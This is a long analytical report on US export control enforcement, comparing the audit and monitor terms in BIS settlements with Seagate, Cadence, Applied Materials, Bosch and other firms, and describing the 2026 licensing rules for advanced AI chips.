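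Axelrod also offered credit for reporting other companies. If a tip leads to enforcement action, BIS will count it in the informant's favour in any later case against the informant, even an unrelated one. Paul, Weiss notes that the memorandum does not explain how much the credit is worth or how long it lasts. Competitors seem the most likely to use this policy. The two drive makers that gave up Huawei's business had a strong reason to report Seagate, which took it over, though there is no public evidence that either did.

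The main objection to the policy is that it gives companies a reason to disclose even when they are unsure whether they broke a rule. Paul, Weiss called the changes controversial and warned that a company that stays silent may later have to defend both the original conduct and the decision not to report it. A company that discloses just to be safe pays its lawyers to prepare the disclosure and invites an investigation into conduct that may have been lawful, and BIS has to sort through more reports that lead nowhere.

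BIS answers that the policy applies only to "deliberate nondisclosure for significant possible violations" (memorandum quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Non-Disclosure of Export Controls Violation May Now Constitute an “Aggravating” Factor*, 2023). A company that overlooked a violation, or found only a trivial one, should not face a higher penalty for not disclosing it.

This deals with minor cases better than with doubtful ones, because a violation only has to be "possible". Suppose the policy had been in force when Seagate received its supplier's warning in January 2021. The sales were plainly significant, and the warning made a violation possible even if Seagate sincerely believed that the rule did not cover its drives. It would have been prudent to tell BIS. The pressure to disclose would have been useful here, since Seagate's reading of the rule was wrong and it kept shipping drives for eight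 more months.

The policy might also discourage companies from checking their own records, because a company cannot deliberately conceal a violation it never found. BIS partly offsets this by giving credit for a good compliance programme. Within the scope of the audits, however, the settlement requires Seagate to look for violations of the foreign direct product rules and to give BIS the records of any it finds, including doubtful ones.

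## Cadence, 2025: a guilty plea with internal audits and no monitor

Cadence sells software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to export those tools to a Chinese military university, and to pay $140.6 million. BIS ordered only internal audits, and prosecutors decided that Cadence needed no monitor. Seagate had to hire an outsider for one of its audits, even though it faced only civil charges.

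### A customer with two names

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, reports to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put the university on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers thought to support simulations of nuclear explosions. The same day, Cadence's export control officer warned colleagues by email that sales to NUDT would now need licences.

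The university was already buying from Cadence's Chinese subsidiary under another name, Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which had been a customer since 2002. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the NUDT campus.

Between September 2015 and September 2020 the subsidiary made 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million. Hardware sales accounted for $22.0 million of this, chip designs that customers can build into their own products for $10.8 million, hardware loans for $9.9 million and software for $2.6 million. (The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, a press release, gives "at least 59" exports, but the plea agreement has at least 56, which matches BIS's charges.)

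The items were lightly controlled, either EAR99 or subject to anti-terrorism controls, and the charges depended on who the customer was. A check of only the product and the destination country would probably have missed the problem.

Cadence admitted in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) that several of the subsidiary's employees knew who the customer was. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that linked CSCC to the People's Liberation Army and resend it without the reference. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of one account executive's 2020 pay.

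More senior people had reason to ask questions. In June 2017 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a senior vice president that CSCC was the design arm of the maker of the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The senior vice president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. BIS found that the finance department treated this as a credit risk, and that Cadence exported another $15.6 million of tools to CSCC.

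In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Such a letter is weak evidence if the customer is a front. Until 2019, Cadence had only one officer responsible for export compliance, and some of the sales staff that officer trained were hiding the customer's identity.

### The transfer to Phytium

Cadence's own compliance team found the problem in mid-2020, when it reviewed the company's customers in China after BIS changed its rules on military customers. The team could find no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's files showed contacts who had NUDT email addresses and hardware installed on NUDT's campus. Cadence dropped CSCC as a customer on 10 September 2020, five months before BIS sent its first subpoena.

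In early October the head of CSCC complained to a Cadence executive about the suspension, writing that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", the Chinese name for Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium. It confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity and obtained written assurances about how Phytium would use the tools. Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence moved software and chip designs to Phytium's account. It stopped on 31 March 2021, before moving any hardware and eight days before Phytium's listing took effect.

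Cadence could not rely on Phytium being unlisted, because the EAR prohibit a company from transferring an item if it knows that the item has already been involved in a violation. Cadence knew by then that the tools had gone to NUDT. BIS brought one charge for transferring the software and designs and another for attempting to transfer the hardware.

That winter, Cadence was preparing its annual inventory audit, which checked equipment rather than export compliance. An employee wrote that CSCC and Phytium "are the same customer", but the audit process required a separate document for each because they had different names in the system. Both documents went in one email to the same person, an NUDT professor. The exchange shows that staff can follow an internal audit procedure correctly while knowing that the customer records are misleading.

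Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* suggests some may consider it aggressive to pursue Cadence for its subsidiary's acts. That objection has some merit for the 56 exports, because employees in China hid the customer's identity from compliance staff. It is weak for Phytium, because Cadence itself signed the transfer agreements after its compliance team had identified NUDT as the real customer.

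### Downloads by listed companies

The other three charges concerned downloads by Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, which had all been Cadence customers before BIS listed them. Cadence had procedures for cutting off listed customers, but gaps in its systems let these three download software from its site at various times between September 2016 and December 2021.

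Most of the downloads were probably of little use, because Cadence had not sent the licence keys needed to unlock them. BIS still treated them as exports. The last download came about ten months after the subpoena, when Cadence was already expanding its compliance programme, which suggests that a technical gap can last for months even at a company that is looking for problems.

### How the penalties add up

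Prosecutors and Cadence agreed that the crime had produced a gross gain of $45.3 million, which was the value of everything delivered, including loaned hardware, not Cadence's profit. The maximum fine was twice the gain, or $90.6 million, and prosecutors took off 20% for cooperation and remediation. Cadence also had to forfeit the $45.3 million.

BIS imposed a separate civil penalty of $95,312,000. Cadence had to pay half of it, and BIS credited the other half once Cadence paid the criminal penalty. Prosecutors also credited part of what Cadence paid to BIS.

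| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million |
| Less credit for payment to BIS | −$24.8 million |
| Forfeiture | $45.3 million |
| Payment to BIS | $47.7 million |
| Total paid | $140.6 million (after rounding) |

The headline penalties total $213.1 million, about a third of which Cadence did not have to pay. After the credits, each agency received exactly $47,656,000 in fines, and the forfeiture was separate. The agencies probably agreed on a combined figure and then chose credits that would split it equally. If so, the $18.1 million cooperation discount may have reduced the announced fine more than it reduced what Cadence paid.

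Cadence paid about 3.1 times the value of its exports to CSCC, whereas Seagate's penalty was about 27% of its sales to Huawei. Cadence's total payment was still less than half of the $336 million in net income that Cadence (2026) reported for the first quarter of 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said strong penalties should deter future wrongdoing, but the announcement did not mention the audits.

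### Credit for cooperation

The Justice Department's National Security Division prosecuted Cadence together with the US Attorney's Office for Northern California. Under the division's policy, companies can earn leniency by voluntarily reporting a crime, cooperating with the investigation and fixing what went wrong. According to DLA Piper (2025), Cadence was the first company to plead guilty in a case coordinated with BIS since the division revised that policy in March 2024.

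Cadence got no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not reported the exports to the division voluntarily and in time. It had stopped selling to CSCC in September 2020, but it received subpoenas from BIS in February 2021 and from a grand jury in November 2023.

Cadence received partial credit for cooperation. It investigated itself, pointed prosecutors to the important documents, including unfavourable ones, and brought an employee from abroad to the United States for an interview. It also agreed to extend the time limits for bringing charges. But it did not act on its own initiative to obtain some employees' communications or arrange interviews with certain staff in China.

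An auditor of the Chinese business would most need those records and people. Cadence's duty to cooperate during probation is also subject to local law, although the company must list and justify anything it withholds. An outside monitor might have met the same obstacle in China.

### Two internal audits for BIS

Cadence must complete two internal audits of its export compliance. The first covers the twelve months from 1 September 2025, with a report due by 1 March 2027. The second covers the following twelve months, with a report due by 1 March 2028. The results go to the same BIS field office in San Jose that receives Seagate's audits.

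Cadence's audits are broader than Seagate's, which are limited to the foreign direct product rules. They cover every export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country that is subject to the EAR, as well as record-keeping and Cadence's supervision of its Chinese subsidiary, but no outsider has to check any of this.

Like Seagate, Cadence must promptly send BIS the export records for any actual or potential violation that an audit finds. Under the order, it "may" also make a voluntary disclosure, so it can decide whether to present the finding as a violation and seek credit for reporting it. BIS depends on the reviewers to find problems, because it receives records only of those they identify.

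BIS can refuse or withdraw Cadence's export licences, or its use of licence exceptions, if the company misses an audit deadline or breaches its plea agreement. Unlike Seagate, Cadence is not under a suspended multi-year denial order. Its settlement also provided for a possible one-year export ban if it failed to pay the civil penalty, but it has since paid, so only the licence condition remains.

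### Reports and certifications for prosecutors

The plea agreement provides for three years of probation from the date of sentencing. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives the period as five years in *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*, but that is the legal maximum. Prosecutors can seek to extend the probation by up to one year if they decide that Cadence has broken the agreement. They can also agree to end the probation early.

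During probation, Cadence must report to prosecutors at least once a year on its compliance programme. The first report describes what Cadence has fixed, what it still plans to improve and what the later reviews should examine. At least two follow-up reviews must take the prosecutors' comments into account. Prosecutors can also ask for more reports and interview any employee about anything in them that is not legally privileged.

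| | BIS | Prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| What they receive | Two internal audit reports | At least three compliance reports |
| Main subject | Whether exports followed the rules | Whether the compliance programme works |
| First deadline | 1 March 2027 | Late July 2026 |
| Last deadline | 1 March 2028 | 30 days before probation ends |
| Main sanction | Loss of export licences | Longer probation or a new prosecution |

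The required programme addresses several of the failures in the case. Cadence must check new customers, review existing ones periodically and have technical controls that cut off access to sensitive technology. It must also provide for "independent internal audit" of its export procedures. The executives in charge of the programme must be able to report directly to internal auditors or the board, which gives them some protection from sales managers. However, everyone involved still works for Cadence.

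Cadence must also promptly tell prosecutors about any evidence or allegation of a possible criminal violation of export or sanctions law. This duty is stricter than the audit terms, which make formal disclosure to BIS optional.

When probation ends, company officers must sign two certifications, one that Cadence has disclosed everything it was required to and one that its compliance programme meets the agreed standard. The agreement brings both under the federal laws on false statements and falsified records, so a signatory who knowingly lies risks prosecution. That gives senior managers a personal reason to ask difficult questions before they sign. The certifications are less useful against violations that employees have hidden from managers.

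Prosecutors alone decide whether Cadence has broken the agreement. If they decide it has, Cadence would have 30 days to respond before they could bring new charges, and they could use its own admissions against it. For smaller failures, they also have the option of a longer probation.

The reports are confidential unless both sides agree to release them, the law requires it, or prosecutors decide that disclosure would help them do their work. The stated reasons are that the reports will probably contain business secrets and that publishing them could discourage cooperation and impede investigations.

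### Why prosecutors found a monitor "unnecessary"

Prosecutors did not require a monitor because of what Cadence had done to fix the problem, the state of its compliance programme, and its agreement to report to them. Since 2020 the company had hired experienced compliance staff, expanded its programme, formalised its training and improved its screening of customers and databases. The Department of Justice and Cadence stated in the plea agreement that the programme was now effective.

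Some evidence supports that judgement. Cadence's compliance staff identified CSCC without prompting from investigators, and none of the charges concerns conduct after December 2021. But the improvements began in 2020, and both the Phytium transfer and some of the prohibited downloads came later. The plea agreement also mentions no outside test of the programme. Prosecutors may have seen more evidence than they published, but the public has to rely on their assurance that the programme works.

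The decision fitted a wider change in Justice Department policy. On 12 May 2025, eleven weeks before the Cadence plea, the head of the department's Criminal Division issued new guidance to the division's staff, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). The prosecutors in the Cadence case worked elsewhere in the department, so the guidance did not directly govern their decision, but their reasons were consistent with it.

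The test appears in a companion memorandum, Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*. Prosecutors should impose a monitor only if they cannot expect the company to build an effective compliance programme, or prevent the misconduct from recurring, without outside supervision. They must also define the monitor's task narrowly enough to limit expense, burden and disruption to the business, as Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier* explains.

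The concern about cost is reasonable because the company normally pays the monitor but is in a poor position to refuse extra work, since a refusal may look like obstruction. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), the new guidance keeps the core of earlier policies but limits costs and budgets, and requires regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) described the previous revision as much the same in substance as the version before it. The law firm Benesch titled its analysis of the new approach *The Exception, Not the Rule* (2025).

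The argument for a monitor is that internal reviewers may miss problems or be reluctant to report them, while a monitor has no sales target and no manager inside the company. At Cadence, sales staff deceived the compliance team for years, and senior people who were not part of the deception did not act on warning signs because they wanted the business.

But unlike ZTE, Cadence had cooperated, though imperfectly, and had spent nearly five years improving its controls before it agreed to plead guilty. The department's decision not to impose a monitor was defensible under its own test.

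Neither agency required even one external audit, which is harder to explain. A single audit costs much less than years of monitoring, and BIS had imposed one on Seagate two years earlier. The rest of the settlement depends on the claim that Cadence's programme was effective, and an outsider could have tested that claim. BIS gave no public reason for accepting internal audits alone.

### Policy since the plea

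The department also began reviewing existing monitorships. By November 2025 it had ended some early and kept others, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025), which describes the policy as part of the administration's "lighter-touch enforcement approach".

In 2026 leniency extended to whether companies face prosecution at all, as the Bosch and Extreme Networks cases showed. Extreme Networks received a non-prosecution agreement covering sales to a blacklisted Russian weapons manufacturer, with penalties of a little over $2.5 million (Appel, 2026: *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*). The term "near-miss" suggests the company fell just short of the conditions for Bosch's treatment.

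If more export cases end without a conviction, and so without probation, Cadence's reporting duties may come to look relatively strict.

### Sentencing and compliance since 2025

The plea agreement proposed a specific sentence, which the judge could accept or reject but not change without reopening the deal. Both sides asked the judge to accept the plea and impose the sentence on the same day, without the usual background report on the defendant.

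Neither side's public statements show when, or whether, the judge sentenced Cadence. The Department of Justice's official page on the case, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), recorded no sentencing when it was last updated that September. Nor did the legal notes in Cadence's financial reports of February and May 2026. The note in the February report, *Commitments and Contingencies*, confirms that the company paid the full $140.6 million during its 2025 financial year. But the agreement required payment within ten business days of signing, so the payment does not prove that the judge had sentenced the company.

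Probation runs from sentencing, so it cannot end before late July 2028 unless prosecutors agree to release Cadence early. The deadlines for the BIS audits do not depend on the court.

In May 2026 Cadence told investors that its audit and compliance duties were continuing, and it reported no breach in the legal note. In the first quarter of 2026 it had finished buying a business it calls D&E, which added about $3.5 billion in goodwill and other intangible assets to its accounts. The plea agreement requires Cadence to extend its export compliance programme to new acquisitions as quickly as practicable, and to audit them where warranted.

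Cadence's first report to prosecutors was due in July 2026, unless they granted an extension. The first BIS audit year ended on 31 August, and the company has until 1 March 2027 to submit the results.

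## Applied Materials, 2026, and how often settlements require an outsider

In February 2026, less than seven months after the Cadence settlement, BIS again let a company audit itself, although this time it imposed the largest fine the law allowed. Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea without licences. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

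### A production process for one customer

Applied used to build its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship them straight to SMIC. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 Applied machines of various kinds for about $1.4 billion. In spring 2020, Applied's Global Trade Group, which advised the company on export rules, expected new restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began to plan a "dual-build" process. The Gloucester plant would start each order, then send the half-built modules and the remaining parts to an Applied plant in South Korea, which would finish and test the modules and ship them to China, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

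BIS issued its "is informed" letter about SMIC on 25 September 2020. The next day a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". Applied also asked BIS for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. Implanter sales to SMIC were worth $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost Applied more than $1 billion a year.

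SMIC went onto the Entity List that December, and the first dual-build shipment left Korea in March 2021. BIS charged Applied with 56 violations involving equipment worth about $126 million. Fifty-four were completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, and two were attempts.

Applied used the process only for SMIC and continued to supply implanters from Gloucester to its other customers. For some models, one of the modules was stored in Korea and then shipped to China unchanged.

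### Why the machines were still American

Applied's trade group believed that the implanters were Korean because the work done in Korea amounted to a "substantial transformation", the test customs officials use to decide where a product comes from. The group relied heavily on the number of hours worked on each machine in Korea. Applied's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment met the group's checklist.

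BIS answered that the phrase "substantial transformation" appears nowhere in the EAR, which cover American items wherever they are. Production had begun in Gloucester, Massachusetts, in response to an order from SMIC, and nearly all the parts needed to finish the machines, including foreign-origin parts, had come from there. Assembly and testing in Korea therefore did not change the machines' origin.

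Applied had also relied on the de minimis rule, under which a foreign-made product usually falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of it. BIS replied that the rule applies only when the American parts go into a foreign-made product, and adding Gloucester parts to a half-built Gloucester machine did not create one. The implanters had an enclosure and a loading unit made in Asia, but these came separately from Singapore and were attached only at SMIC's factory.

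This reasoning is convincing on the facts, but BIS limited its conclusion to work abroad that involves "little or no" foreign content shipped from outside the United States, and it did not say how much would make a difference. Applied would have had a better argument if it had bought a large share of the parts in Asia. The law firm ArentFox Schiff writes that the case raises significant questions about items that companies assemble abroad from American components.

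Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) refers to evidence of "active evasion" by Applied. But BIS did not charge evasion and repeatedly called Applied's view a misunderstanding in its order, as Applied Materials (2026) did in its announcement. Both descriptions could be partly right, since Applied plainly designed the process to keep selling to SMIC without waiting for licences but may have believed that this was legal.

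The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. Applied is therefore not on probation and does not have to report to prosecutors, so BIS's order is the only source of continuing scrutiny from the case.

### Two internal audits

The fine was exactly twice the value of the equipment, the maximum. BIS usually settles for less, often much less, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. BIS probably classed Applied's case as egregious and not self-disclosed.

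The order requires Applied to complete "two (2) internal audits". Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* and Arnold & Porter's summary also describe the audits as internal. Press reports disagreed about whether outsiders would carry them out, and BIS (2026) mentioned only "multiple audits" in its press release.

| | First audit | Second audit |
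|---|---|---|
| Type | Internal | Internal |
| Year covered | 2026 | 2027 |
| Report due | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2028 |

The audits cover chipmaking equipment that Applied sends to China, or transfers within it, under the EAR. Nobody has to audit the period between the last charged violation in July 2022 and the end of 2025. Seagate's external audit, by contrast, mainly covered the years before its settlement. As in the Seagate and Cadence cases, Applied must send BIS the records of any possible violation that an audit finds.

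The press release also says that Applied will make "annual certifications" in connection with the audits. The order and settlement agreement don't require these, nor do they require any executive to vouch for the audits. They mention only one certification, due within twelve months, that Applied has continued to train its staff on export rules.

Applied is under a suspended three-year denial order until February 2029, about seven months after the second report is due. As with Seagate, a late payment or a missed audit deadline could trigger the order, but a bad audit result would not.

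Internal audits are poorly suited to catching the kind of mistake Applied made. Sales staff at Cadence hid the facts from the compliance team, whereas Applied's trade group knew the facts and misread the law. An internal auditor using the group's checklist would probably have approved all 54 shipments. An outside export lawyer would have been more likely to ask where in the EAR the "substantial transformation" test came from.

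BIS has since told Applied that the test is wrong, and reports that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments have left. This mistake is unlikely to happen again, but the company's own auditors could still overlook a different misreading of the rules.

### A count of six settlements

Seagate's outside auditor looks like an exception, judging by a small sample of six BIS settlements with companies between April 2023 and June 2026. These were chosen because the orders, or in one case a law firm's summary, set out the audit terms.

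| Company | Settlement | BIS penalty | Audits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | $300 million | One external, two internal |
| Cadence | July 2025 | $95.3 million | Two internal |
| Exyte | January 2026 | $1.5 million | None |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $252.5 million | Two internal |
| Coastal | April 2026 | $1.7 million, suspended | One internal |
| Bosch | June 2026 | $36.2 million | None |

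BIS required no audit in two cases, only internal audits in three, and an external audit in one. Of the eight audits it ordered, only one had to be external. It did not require a monitor in any of the cases.

Six cases are too few to establish how often BIS requires an outsider. Even in a random sample, one case in six would be statistically compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 64%. These six are also far from random, because all involve Chinese technology customers and none dates from 2024.

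The sample leaves out at least three other settlements. BIS announced settlements with Luminultra Technologies in October 2025 (BIS, 2025) and Vizocom in February 2026 (BIS, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) describes the third, which concerned 19 violations that Teledyne FLIR had itself reported. There are probably more, because BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million, and Cadence, the only company in the sample that settled that year, paid $140.6 million.

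Within the sample, a larger fine did not bring closer scrutiny. Applied's penalty was about seven times Seagate's as a share of the sales involved, but only Seagate had to hire an outsider. BIS suspended the entire fine for Coastal, a maker of chipmaking equipment, because the company had little ability to pay. Coastal must still audit its own compliance programme within nine months of the order, after at most a few months of training. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026), BIS alleged that Coastal had lacked formal export compliance procedures or had not known about the licence requirements.

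Whether a settlement requires an audit seems to depend more on self-disclosure than on the size of the fine. Exyte and Bosch, the two companies not required to have an audit, had both reported themselves. Exyte, a German engineering company, disclosed that its Chinese subsidiary had arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 items, such as flowmeters, to a SMIC factory project. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* attributes the violations to inadequate compliance controls but requires only payment. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99-Related Violations in China* (2026) concludes that self-disclosure lowered Exyte's fine and probably helped it avoid a denial order.

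Bosch's treatment is more surprising because its compliance staff made the same kind of mistake as Applied's. In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany confused the de minimis rule with the foreign direct product rule and told a Bosch subsidiary by email that it could sell sensors to Huawei. The subsidiary relied on that email for four years, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). Compliance staff repeatedly released Huawei orders that Bosch's system had blocked.

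Several suppliers warned the subsidiary. In June 2023 one described Seagate's $300 million penalty, but a Bosch compliance employee dismissed the warning as the supplier's "internal policy". For most of the period, Bosch's US export controls team consisted mainly of two people, one of them part-time. BIS concluded that the team lacked expertise and resources.

BIS nevertheless gave Bosch credit for stopping the sales, disclosing them promptly, cooperating fully and investing in better compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. A good argument for sparing such companies an audit is that fewer would come forward if disclosure led to one. But self-disclosure is better evidence that a company is honest than that it understands the rules. If BIS treats AI companies the same way, one that reports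 its own violation may well avoid an audit.

### The State Department's outside officers

The State Department controls exports of weapons and other military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It settles serious cases through consent agreements, and four recent agreements each required at least one external audit.

| Company | Penalty | External audits | Other oversight |
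|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2024 | $51 million | Two | Special compliance officer |
| RTX, 2024 | $200 million | At least one | External special compliance officer for at least 24 months |
| GE Aerospace, April 2026 | $36 million | At least one | On-site reviews by the State Department |
| BAE Systems' US subsidiary, August 2026 | $36 million | At least one | External special compliance officer for at least 24 months |

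A special compliance officer oversees how the company carries out the agreement. Boeing's officer had to "monitor, oversee, and promote" its compliance with the arms export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$51 Million Fine, Compliance Measures Imposed for Export Violations*. Outside consultants audited whether Boeing's remedial measures worked. The closest equivalent in a BIS case is the coordinator that ZTE had to accept in 2018.

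The RTX agreement resolved 750 violations and runs for three years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 Million Penalty for Hundreds of Export Violations* explains that the State Department suspended $100 million of the penalty provided the company spends it on compliance measures set out in the agreement. For GE Aerospace, the same firm's *$36 Million Penalty, Compliance Measures Imposed for Export Violations* lists both an external audit and visits by State Department staff. None of the four BIS orders that require audits provides for such visits.

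BAE contrasts most sharply with Bosch. It had voluntarily disclosed all but one of its alleged violations, cooperated fully and improved its compliance programme, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 Million Penalty for Export Violations* (2026). Its penalty was almost the same as Bosch's, and it still had to accept an outside officer and an external audit. Lester's *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026) reports that the department cited BAE's cooperation as a reason for not barring it from exports under the ITAR.

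BAE's disclosures had also revealed inexperienced compliance staff and insufficient written procedures. BIS found similar weaknesses at Bosch, but only the State Department responded by sending in outsiders.

Four agreements are too few to prove a rule, and the comparison is uneven because the BIS sample includes small cases such as Exyte's. But case size cannot explain the whole difference, because BIS let Applied audit itself even though Applied's fine was seven times BAE's.

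### Why the agencies might differ

Neither agency seems to have explained the difference publicly. The most concrete possible reason is that the State Department can threaten larger fines. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, compared the two systems in February 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reported that fines for military exports can reach $1.2 million per violation, compared with BIS's fixed sum of about $374,000. For 750 low-value violations, the maximum would be $900 million under the military rules and about $281 million under BIS's. A company facing the larger sum has more reason to accept an outside officer in exchange for a lower penalty.

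Peters said BIS's fines were too low to deter violations or "create a culture of compliance in companies", but he was arguing for higher fines and did not offer this as a reason for using internal audits. Low fines would also be a weak explanation in Applied's case, because BIS could threaten the company with a three-year export ban and the loss of its licences. Applied made about 90% of its revenue abroad, so this was probably a stronger threat than any fine.

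The type of goods may matter more. A mistake with weapons technology can do direct military harm. Defence contractors also depend on the government as a customer, which makes it hard for them to refuse an outsider. Most of the items in the BIS sample were lightly controlled civilian products that needed a licence only because of who was buying them. This might justify less scrutiny in ordinary cases, but less so for chipmaking equipment that BIS had restricted because it might serve China's military.

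The Justice Department's recent reluctance to appoint monitors cannot explain the gap, since the State Department required outsiders at GE Aerospace and BAE in 2026 under the same administration.

The State Department also has a practical way to fund oversight. It suspends half of a fine and lets the company spend that money on compliance instead. BIS collected the full $252.5 million from Applied. Suspending 5% on similar terms would have left about $12.6 million for an external audit and other improvements.

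BIS could adopt much of the State Department's approach under its existing settlement guidance. AI companies' chips and software mostly fall under BIS's rules, so that choice could determine whether an outsider examines their records.

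## Advanced AI chips: who could break the rules, and how

The export control cases against Seagate, Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch involved hard drives, design software, chipmaking machines and sensors, respectively. BIS controls advanced AI chips more strictly than most of those goods. A designer, a foundry, a server maker, a distributor and a data-centre operator may all handle a chip before an AI developer uses it, and any of them can break the rules. So far, though, most public cases over AI chips have been prosecutions of individuals.

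### The controls in late 2026

BIS grades AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The controls cover chips above certain performance thresholds, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

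In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it had exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small amounts of computing power. Companies had 120 days before they had to comply, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (BIS issued this rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.)

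No single worldwide system has replaced the framework. Whether a chip needs a licence now depends on where it is going, who owns the customer and, for data centres, whom the customer serves:

| Destination or customer | BIS's approach |
|---|---|
| China or Macau, for chips up to about the level of the H200, shipped from the United States | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter makes certain certifications |
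| China or Macau, for more powerful chips | Licence needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| A company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or Macau | Licence needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the customer has a US headquarters or ultimate parent |
| A data centre anywhere that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or Macau | Licence needed; case-by-case review |

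Exporters also need licences to send advanced AI chips to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and to some countries that BIS considers risky for other reasons, including the United Arab Emirates.

Under these policies, a Chinese company can get a case-by-case review if it wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it faces a presumption of refusal from BIS if it wants them for a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

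BIS chose the five named countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Exporters that rely on the exception for American-owned customers must report to BIS. BIS has also warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

The data-centre requirement applies when companies based in China or another embargoed country get access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, which is small by the standards of leading AI developers, so the rule could affect fairly modest operators. The requirement exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

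### From the chip designer to the AI developer

Under the destination requirements, if a company sends a controlled chip to China without a licence, BIS can bring its basic civil charge without proving that anyone knew where the chip was going. But under the new rule's data-centre requirement, a shipment to a data centre in, say, Japan needs a licence only if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply Chinese companies above the threshold.

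The table gives one likely violation for each type of company. It covers civil cases only, since prosecutors must always prove wilfulness.

| Company | Example of a violation | Must BIS show knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Exports chips to China without a licence, or breaks a condition of the licence | No |
| Foundry | Makes a controlled chip for a Chinese-owned design company and delivers it without a licence | No |
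| Server maker | Ships servers to a Malaysian-owned reseller in Malaysia without a licence | No |
| Distributor | Sends servers on from Singapore to China without a licence | No |
| Data-centre operator | Starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese-owned company without a licence | Yes |
| AI developer | Buys or uses servers that it knows someone smuggled | Yes |

BIS now requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in certain countries. A foundry that accepts a customer's description of a chip without checking may therefore break the rules even if it believed the description.

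The rule also weakens server makers' legal position. Before November, a maker could in practice ship to Malaysia without a licence. If the buyer secretly sent the servers on to China, the maker could argue that its export had been lawful. Now the shipment to Malaysia needs a licence unless the customer is American-owned, and shipping without a required licence is a violation whatever the maker believed about the final destination.

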